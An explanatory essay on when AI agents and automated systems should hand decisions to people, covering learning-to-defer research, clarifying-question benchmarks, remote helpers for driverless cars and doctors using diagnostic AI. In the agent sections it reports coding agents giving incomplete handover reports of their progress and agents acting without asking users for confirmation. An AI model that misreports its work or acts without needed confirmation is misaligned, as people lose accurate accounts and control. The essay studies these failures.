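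By the main theorem, the agent's shortfall from the mentor's safety shrinks at least as fast as *T*^(−1/(2*n*+1)), and the number of questions it asks grows no faster than *T*^((4*n*+1)/(4*n*+2)), ignoring constants and logarithms. Here *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

A longer job means more questions in total, but they make up a smaller share of the steps. With one dimension, the formula allows about 100,000 questions in a million steps, or one every ten steps. Over a trillion steps, it allows one every hundred. With ten dimensions, the share falls to one in ten only after 10⁴² steps, more than any agent will ever take. These are upper limits, so an agent may ask fewer questions in practice.

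Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to doing a job well when some errors are irreversible. They also tightened the limit on questions, though with ten dimensions it still takes 10²² steps to fall to one question per ten steps. They call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has yet. Even an imperfect measure could be useful. The corner where the Road Runner agent waited for the Coyote looked unlike the rest of the game, so a check for unfamiliar situations might have called a person back.

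### When to hand a case to an expert

The guarantee compares the agent with its mentor, so it is worth little if the mentor is often wrong. A separate line of research, called learning to defer, includes the expert's errors in the decision. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train one function to make predictions and another to decide which cases go to the expert. The best rule for that decision, which *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) traces back to work by Chow in 1970, is to hand over when

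expert's expected loss + cost of asking < agent's expected loss.

Suppose an agent handles insurance claims, and a wrong decision takes 60 minutes to fix. On a difficult claim, the agent is wrong 20% of the time, so its expected loss is 12 minutes. A human expert is wrong 5% of the time, an expected loss of 3 minutes, and needs 5 minutes to review the claim. The agent should hand the claim over because the expert's total of 8 minutes is less than 12. On an easier claim, where the agent is wrong 10% of the time and the expert still 5%, the agent should decide alone because its expected loss of 6 minutes is less than the expert's 8.

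If the expert's error rate on the difficult claim were 15%, handing it over would take 9 + 5 = 14 minutes, and the agent should keep the claim even though the expert is more accurate. The error rate could reach that level within a day if the expert gets tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) adapts the rule to let the expert's reliability change over time, so the same claim may go to the expert in the morning and stay with the agent in the afternoon.

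The agent also needs an accurate estimate of its error rate. If it estimates the rate on the difficult claim at 10% when the true rate is 20%, it keeps the claim and loses four minutes on average. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a language model that can pass work to a stronger one, and finds that the method depends on how accurate the weaker model's confidence is.

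### Do language-model agents ask at the right moments?

For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with "quick" left undefined. The agents could put questions to a simulated colleague, who answered only if a question addressed one of the gaps.

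With all the facts supplied, four leading models solved 86 to 91% of the database tasks and 67 to 85% of the programming tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to find out what was missing, they solved only 5 to 39% of the database tasks and 1 to 9% of the programming tasks. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked for 61% of the missing facts and GPT-5.3-Codex asked for 14%. On programming tasks, no model asked for more than 36%. Only 26 to 57% of the questions addressed a real gap.

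The scoring exaggerates the problem somewhat, because an agent had to fill every gap to pass, and real work is often less strict. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four gaps will find all four only about 14% of the time.

Newer models ask clarifying questions more often, but not always about what the user left out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who left some of their requirements unsaid. When the task was to find information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model asked in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions from all models, only 24% concerned something the user had left out, and more than half concerned something the user had already said.

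Agents can also fail to ask for help when they have plenty of evidence that they are stuck. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents solvable repair tasks and then broke their working environment, for example by making the files read-only. In 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, the agent gathered enough evidence to show this, on average by about the eighth step. Yet a third of the runs continued to the 80-step limit.

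When the researchers gave agents a tool for handing the problem to a person and told them that an unfinished task was acceptable, the share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool also led to a few handovers that a retry would have avoided, and one model hardly used it. When agents did hand over, 35.7% of their reports only partly described their progress and testing, so whoever picked up the work would need extra time to work out what had been done.

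### Fewer and better questions

Asking more questions doesn't reliably lead to more success. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from 250 software bug reports and let different models question a simulated user before a coding agent started work. They trained a small model of their own, CLARITI (8 billion parameters), to ask about things that matter to the repair and that a user can be expected to know.

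| Who asked the questions | Average number of questions | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| Nobody, but with the full bug report | 0 | 41.6% |

CLARITI solved three more tasks than GPT-5 out of 250, so the two did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 41% fewer questions. It asked more often for error messages and screenshots, which help a lot in locating a fault. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the part of the training that favoured answerable questions, the model still asked 2.5 questions per task, but success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than not asking at all. They think useless questions do harm by filling the agent's working text with irrelevant material.

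*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gets a similar result without training. Its method estimates how much an answer would improve the outcome and asks only if that outweighs the burden of the question, much as Horvitz proposed for LookOut. On one benchmark, it satisfied 56 to 59% of users' preferences with about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask, which satisfied 44%. It also did slightly better than an agent that always asked.

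Training can improve the timing of questions as well as their content. Trinh and colleagues gave a 32-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each that didn't, plus a bonus at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Even without the bonus, asking a question raises the expected reward if it has more than a 25% chance of addressing a gap. After training, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it probably learned a general ability to detect missing information.

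The simulated people in these experiments answer at once and never get annoyed, so the results show how many questions an agent needs but not how much attention or waiting time they take. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), trained models asked much better questions, but when they could choose how many to ask, they stopped too early and missed available information. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports a more worrying side effect of training with simulated users who described their needs incompletely. Agents sometimes acted without asking for confirmation, which could do the most harm to the inexperienced users the training was meant to help.

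## Remote helpers for driverless cars

The overseers in the Atari experiments could slow the game until they could keep up, but traffic limits how long a car on a public road can wait for help. Engineers have built two forms of human backup. In one, a person in the car must take the wheel within seconds. In the other, nobody in the car has to drive, and when the software is uncertain, the car slows or stops and a worker in a distant office gives advice.

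The person in the car is on the loop for the whole trip, so each car needs one person. The remote worker is in the loop for only a few decisions and can serve many cars, as long as they don't all need help at once.

### Taking back the wheel

Takeover time is how long a driver takes to respond when the car asks them to take control. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) pooled 129 experiments and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone. At 110 km/h, a car travels more than 80 metres in 2.7 seconds.

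Some drivers can take much longer than average to take back control from an automated car. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator without any emergency. The median takeover time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those reading a magazine, but the slowest driver took almost 26 seconds, long enough to travel nearly 800 metres at motorway speed. A warning time based on the median would be too short for half of drivers.

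A driver may still steer badly after taking the wheel. Merat and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, much like Bainbridge's out-of-practice plant operators. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take Over!"*, compared warnings of five and seven seconds and found that drivers with less warning reacted sooner but generally worse.

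These experiments measure how people respond to an alarm, but sometimes no alarm comes and the driver has to notice the problem unaided. This is hard for the reason Bainbridge gave: a car that drives well for hours gives its driver almost nothing to do. Each uneventful trip also makes it seem safer to look at a phone.

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the car gave no warning until the last fraction of a second. The safety driver, whose only job was to watch, had been looking at a phone until about one second before the crash. By the averages above, 5.6 seconds would have been enough for an attentive driver to brake or swerve.

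### What a remote helper sees and does

Remote help avoids this problem because nobody has to watch an uneventful road. Seven companies described their arrangements in early 2026 in reply to questions from Senator Edward Markey. At Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, a request goes roughly as follows:

1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure, and sends a question.
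2. Software assigns the question to a free worker whom Waymo has certified for that type of request.
3. The worker looks at live and recorded camera views and a 3D map of what the sensors detect, according to Techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage*. They answer the question or suggest a path around an obstacle.
4. The car's software checks the advice against current conditions, and may follow it, delay it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, the car put off taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.
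5. The worker returns to the pool and waits for a question from any other car.

The exchange takes seconds on average, according to Waymo's letter to the senator. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds one way for workers in the United States and 250 for those in the Philippines. The car never depends on the worker to avoid a collision, so this delay matters much less than it would for someone steering remotely.

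Most of the companies say their helpers cannot drive the cars. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, limits its helpers to giving information and advice (Aurora, 2026). If no helper responds, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. Tesla allows a remote worker to take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

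The car thus keeps control of its movements, but a helper's answer can still determine what it does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the companies' replies, cites a federal investigation involving a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a helper gave the car incorrect information. A car can reject a path that would hit something its sensors detect, but it is much less able to reject a wrong answer to a question it could not settle itself.

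### How many cars can one person help?

Research on human-robot interaction has a simple formula for fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich proposed the measure in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), and Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues developed it further in *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). In its usual form,

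fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again. Dividing neglect time by interaction time gives the number of other robots the person can attend to while one runs unattended. Adding one for the unattended robot gives the total the person can handle.

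Suppose a car runs for an hour between requests and each request takes a minute. One helper can then serve 60/1 + 1 = 61 cars. If the car runs for only six minutes between requests, the helper can serve 6/1 + 1 = 7. The same fleet would therefore need almost nine times as many helpers, even though each car still drives alone for six minutes out of seven.

The figure of 61 holds only if each car requests help just as the helper finishes with the previous one. Real requests arrive irregularly. Sometimes three come together, and two cars must wait. At other times none come, and the helper cannot work ahead. As the number of cars grows, the helper has less spare time to clear the queue, so waits become much longer.

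Standard queueing theory gives the size of this effect. The table assumes that there is one helper, that each car runs for an hour on average between requests, and that requests come at random and take a minute on average to handle.

| Cars per helper (illustrative) | Share of time the helper is busy | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 49% | 50 seconds |
| 45 | 71% | 2 minutes |
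| 61 | 91% | nearly 6 minutes |

At the supposed limit of 61 cars, the average car waits almost six minutes for one minute of help. Even at half that number, the wait is nearly as long as the help. Missy Cummings and colleagues later added waiting time to the fan-out formula, which lowered their estimates of how many drones one operator could manage.

A shared pool of helpers shortens the queue considerably. If 70 people serve 3,000 of these cars, there are about 43 cars per helper, but a car waits only if all 70 helpers are busy. Typically about 49 are busy, and fewer than one request in a hundred has to wait. Certification weakens this advantage somewhat, because a question can only go to someone qualified to answer it. The calculation also assumes that cars need help independently of one another.

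### Cruise in 2023

The first detailed public figures on human support for driverless cars were about Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company. In November 2023, a month after a serious collision that led Cruise to ground its fleet, the New York Times reported that workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles and that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle.

Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, answered that the mileage figure counted how often cars opened a remote session (Newsio, *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles*, 2023). The cars often opened one before they were certain to need it, and many resolved the problem before a human looked. Many other sessions were requests to confirm that it was fine to proceed, which took seconds. The cars received help for 2 to 4% of their time in driverless mode. Cruise then confirmed that its cars opened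 a session every four to five miles (Gizmodo, *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*).

These figures are consistent. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, driving four to five miles takes 16 to 20 minutes, and 2 to 4% of that is about 20 to 50 seconds per session.

Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless vehicles, according to *Shocker* in The Truth About Cars. If a car needs help 4% of the time, the fan-out formula allows 25 cars per person, and at 2% it allows 50. Cruise's assistants each had fewer cars than either limit, so they were busy between 30 and 80% of the time. They probably needed the spare time because of the queues described above.

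The figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle does not contradict this, because it covers all operations staff, and a position staffed around the clock takes several employees to fill. It does show that a small team answering questions can be a small part of the human work behind a driverless fleet. People must also clean and repair the cars and collect those that break down.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote helpers on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 43 cars per helper, although some cars would have been charging or parked. Human Progress notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since relaxed the rule.

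The figures also show that Waymo's cars do nearly all of the driving. Seventy people on duty at all times provide 705,600 minutes of work a week, which is less than two minutes per ride even if they never pause. The true amount of help must be lower, because the pool needs idle time and some of its members handle other jobs, such as responding to collisions.

How often the cars request help is unknown. All seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey how frequently helpers intervene. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it would not be very informative, because the cars resolve the vast majority of requests before anyone answers and may request help as an extra precaution even when they could confidently proceed.

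This makes it impossible to calculate what the helpers add. Waymo reports 90% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles, but that figure covers the cars and helpers together. A useful comparison would count how many of the helpers' answers changed what the car did, and how many of those changes were improvements. If most questions resolve without help, many of the checks may have little value. Each check takes only a few seconds, so Waymo had no strong reason to remove them.

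The ratio from February may no longer hold. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo offered rides in 13 metropolitan areas by September 2026 and does not disclose its exact fleet sizes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car first sent a helper a request to confirm that it could proceed, then waited for the reply.

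Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. Some traffic lights had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 3 p.m., the company began to bring some cars back because its depots had lost power. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above normal and replies slowed, so cars waited at dark intersections for answers. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and began to park the cars or call them back. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had phoned the company that day to ask it to remove the cars immediately, according to Lightsource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*.

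Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. This figure counts stops, though several accounts report it as more than 1,500 stalled cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In just over 60 cases someone had to fetch the car, and emergency workers moved two of them.

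The 1,593 stops include cars held up by ordinary congestion as well as those stopped at dark signals. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Even if every stop had been at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one stop for every four signals crossed. But a single stationary car can block a lane for everyone behind it, including other driverless cars. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that helpers may need to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as an independent case.

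Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was overloaded too. The city's emergency dispatchers called it 31 times (KTVU, *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*), and one spent 53 minutes on hold (KQED, *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transport authority's summary of a city hearing, lists three cars that directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut.

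The burden of waiting usually falls on the person who delegated the task, but here much of it fell on people who had never ordered a Waymo. Stopping when the software is uncertain can keep a car from making a wrong move, but it is only safe if the car isn't in anyone's way.

### Why average staffing fails

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Each car did what Waymo had designed it to do, but hundreds of them sent the same question to remote helpers at the same time.

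An invented example shows how quickly this overwhelms a pool of helpers. With the 3,000 cars and 70 helpers from before, about 49 helpers are normally busy. Suppose the power fails in a city where 600 of the cars are driving, and those cars start requesting help every six minutes instead of every hour. Each request still takes one minute to answer. The 600 cars would need 86 helpers and the other 2,400 would need 39, for a total of 125 working without a pause. With only 70, the queue grows until the average car waits nearly ten minutes, and the 600 cars spend almost two-thirds of their time waiting for or receiving an answer.

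If the helpers answer questions in the order they arrive, cars in every other city also wait ten minutes. A shared pool works well when cities are busy at different times, but it can also let a local emergency delay cars across the country.

Real requests probably grow harder during a crisis too. A helper who normally confirms a clear intersection in seconds may have to study one where police are directing traffic by hand. The outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and helpers depend on those networks for video. Waymo blames the backlog of requests, so lost connections may have played little part that day. An earthquake, however, could both increase the number of requests and cut the connections helpers need to answer them.

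The average number of requests is therefore a poor basis for staffing. An hourly forecast can prepare a company for busy Friday evenings, but power cuts, floods and large fires affect many cars at once, which is also when a blocked street does the most harm. Staffing for the worst hour would mean paying dozens of people to sit idle almost all the rest of the time. They would also get little practice at the unusual cases they were there to handle, which is the problem Bainbridge described.

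### Fewer questions or more helpers

Waymo responded mainly by reducing the number of requests its cars send to remote helpers. It wrote that it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it began operating and was now adapting them to a much larger fleet. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there more context, so it needs to send fewer requests. Staff also get an automatic alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so they can act sooner than they did in December.

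In the invented example, marking a region is a better remedy than hiring. If the 600 cars each requested help every half hour instead of every six minutes, the whole fleet would need about 59 helpers and the queue would almost disappear. Hiring would take more than 55 extra people, all on duty at the right moment, to achieve the same result. Marking a region is still a human intervention, but one decision replaces hundreds of nearly identical ones.

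The change also makes sense under LookOut's formula. When a reply takes five seconds, even a small chance of preventing a crash justifies asking about a dark traffic light, but when it takes ten minutes and the car is blocking an ambulance, asking may do more harm than good. A fixed uncertainty threshold for asking doesn't account for this difference. A better rule would raise the threshold as the queue grows, or send the car to a safe parking place before it reaches the next dark intersection.

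Requiring fewer confirmations removes a safeguard in unusual conditions, when the software is more likely to be wrong. Taking cars off the road avoids that risk but leaves passengers without a ride. Zoox, another driverless-taxi company, told the senator that it monitors how busy its helpers are and can call in more of them or reduce the number of available taxis. If Waymo had suspended its service at the first sharp rise in requests, it would have lost up to an hour of fares and perhaps avoided much of the blockage.

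Waymo also told the city that it had improved its staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and set up a system to handle the most urgent problems first. At the hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how many people it had added or how many cars it has per helper. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that in January the company had declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo published its count of stops three weeks later.

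Without such figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new arrangements would withstand another blackout. After the outage, Cummings, now at George Mason University, argued that regulators need to set rules for remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025). One rule was already on the way in California, where state law has since July 2026 required operators of driverless cars to let emergency workers reach a human within 30 seconds. A small team can meet that standard on an ordinary day, so a useful test would measure response times during a surge in demand.

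KQED reported that Waymo cars disrupted traffic in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, and that the mayor then asked the state to set requirements for how driverless cars perform in extraordinary conditions. As the service spreads to more cities, its cars keep meeting unexpected situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

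## Doctors working with diagnostic AI

Waymo does not publish how often its helpers' answers improve what a car does, but medical researchers have measured something similar. They give the same cases to doctors, to an AI and to doctors using the AI, then compare the results to see whether a person's intervention helps.

### The better of the two alone

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment tested people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone.

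The differences were measured with Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary). If exam scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

| Experiments | *g*, combination against the better alone | On that exam |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | 2.3 points lower |
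| Person better alone | +0.46 | 4.6 points higher |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | 5.4 points lower |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | 2.7 points lower |
| Creating text, images or other content | +0.19 | 1.9 points higher, possibly by chance |

People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.64). The AI therefore usually helped the person, but on average, using only the stronger of the two would have been better.

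In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and others in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone.

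Most of these experiments used older AI systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), by the same researchers, used AI agents to collect and analyse experiments on generative AI. Across 420 papers, people again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI again did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the result agrees with the earlier one, and almost none of the studies overlap.

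As AI improves, it will outperform people on more tasks, and giving a person the final say has tended to lower scores on tasks where the AI is stronger.

### How radiologists misjudge an AI's prediction

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated why good advice can fail to help. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. Accuracy here means agreement with five experienced chest specialists.

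The radiologists spent an average of 2.79 minutes on each patient, and the AI's predictions made them about 4% slower. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, even though their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

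Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

In an invented case that illustrates the two errors, a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result that is ten times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If this evidence is independent of the radiologist's, the odds should rise to 10 to 4, or 71%. A perfect reasoner gives both sources a weight of 1 (the weights multiply the logarithms of the odds). The radiologists behaved as if they gave the AI a weight of 0.26 and themselves 0.88, which would raise the probability to only about 35%.

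But suppose the AI reacted to a shadow that the radiologist had already taken into account. Its result then adds no information, so the estimate should stay at 20%. The radiologist raises it to 35% anyway, which is too high.

The researchers then used the AI's prediction for each case to work out who should decide it, assuming that a human reading costs $10. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Even if a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take part in only about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Compared with having a radiologist read every case unaided, the most accurate division of cases led to fewer costly errors and saved $4.90 of the radiologist's time per case.

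This calculation considers one disease at a time, and the AI was an image classifier that gave no explanations for its outputs. Training might also correct the radiologists' errors. A reader who combined both sources perfectly would have beaten 86% of the radiologists, so there was something to gain from working together. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026) reanalysed the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that most never told participants whether their answers were right. Humans and AI together tended to do better in the studies that gave this feedback, but only experiments that vary the feedback can show whether it was the cause.

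### Doctors with language models

A language model can explain its reasoning and answer questions, which might make its advice easier to judge. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through up to six difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They took 519 seconds per case instead of 565, which could also be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

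This result is less damning for the doctors than it looks, because the researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own. GPT-4's score also comes from only three attempts at the six cases. As *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out, the trial did not test why the doctors gained so little.

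In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) got a better result with the same cases by having the doctor and a customised GPT-4 each analyse a case. The system then listed where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The 70 doctors scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the doctor went first, against 75% without the AI. This closed most of the gap between the doctors and the AI, which scored 87% alone. That score was not significantly different from that of the doctors using it, so there is still no sign that the doctors improved on the AI.

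When the doctor went first, the AI often repeated the doctor's diagnoses in a list that was meant to be independent, which made the list less useful as a second opinion. In a sample of these cases, the list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

Other trials also found that AI helps doctors, at least in some respects:

- With GPT-4, doctors made better decisions about treatment and further tests in a trial of 92 physicians (*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*).
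- In simulated consultations, live AI suggestions raised the share in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from about 62% to 75% (*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 2026).
- In rheumatology, a language model certified for medical use in Europe saved doctors time but did not make them more accurate, as RheumNow reported.

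Newer models have not removed the gap between assisted doctors and the AI alone. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, describe a randomised study in which 101 general physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that doctors had referred to specialists. Those with access to GPT-5.4 did better than those without AI, but worse than many AI systems working alone. On average they exchanged fewer than two rounds of messages with the model, and they often left out its good advice. Adding all of the model's recommendations to the doctors' plans would have produced higher scores than either the doctors or the model achieved, so the doctors did know things the model had missed.

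Doctors can also accept too much of an AI's advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant that cited medical sources. With its help, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong. When the assistant was wrong and the doctor had been right, the doctor accepted the assistant's answer in 15 of 23 cases if a citation seemed to support it, but in only 2 of 25 if none did. The assistant was right more often when its sources supported it, so citations were useful evidence, but they also made doctors more likely to accept its answer when it was wrong.

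Together, the later trials indicate that language models can help doctors, contrary to the earlier impression. They provide much weaker evidence that a doctor's review improves on what a strong model produces alone.

### Sorting scans in Sweden

The MASAI trial in Sweden used AI to decide how much human attention each breast scan needed. In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. They look at hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to the German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

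In MASAI, an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes how scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two. The AI also helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

Most of the saving comes from low-risk scans. If one scan in ten gets two readers and the rest get one, 100,000 scans need 110,000 readings instead of 200,000. In the trial, reading work fell by 44%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers (Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*). *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026) puts this at 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, without a significant rise in false alarms.

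Finding more cancers is not enough if screening also misses more dangerous ones. Researchers therefore count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan and before the next screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for nearly 106,000 women:

| | AI sorting and support | Two readers without AI |
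|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The trial therefore shows that halving the number of readers for most scans did not cause many more missed cancers, but it does not prove that the change reduced them.

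The extra detections are harder to interpret. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening might have found many of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel views the extra detections favourably because most of the additional tumours were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would show how much the women benefited.

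MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported breast screening to have reported results by early 2026, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. It tested the AI's sorting of scans and its help with finding cancers together, so it cannot separate their effects. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not test the AI deciding alone. It did show that giving every scan a second human reading was a poor use of time.

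In Norwegian data, the version of the AI that MASAI used gave its highest score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. The other cancers, about one in eight, would have gone to a single radiologist, and the programme would have missed them without that person. A newer version gave its highest score to 93.5%.

### Why dividing cases can work better

A reviewer can improve on an AI only by correcting more errors than they introduce. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a reviewer corrects half of its ten errors. That adds five correct answers, but wrongly overruling five of the AI's 90 correct answers would cancel the gain. If the AI improves to 98 correct answers and the reviewer still corrects half of its errors, wrongly overruling just one of the 98 would cancel the gain.

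Dividing the cases avoids this because the person decides only those where they are likely to do better. In the next example, an AI is confident about 700 of 1,000 X-rays and unsure about 300. The accuracy figures are invented but follow the pattern in the radiology experiment, where the AI's predictions helped when it was confident and did harm when it was unsure. The reading times are those Agarwal and colleagues measured.

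| Who decides (illustrative) | Correct of 700 where AI is confident | Correct of 300 where AI is unsure | Total correct | Radiologist's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 686 | 210 | 896 | 0 |
| Radiologist | 644 | 255 | 899 | 46.5 |
| Radiologist who sees every AI prediction | 665 | 240 | 905 | 48 |
| AI if confident, otherwise radiologist | 686 | 255 | 941 | 14 |

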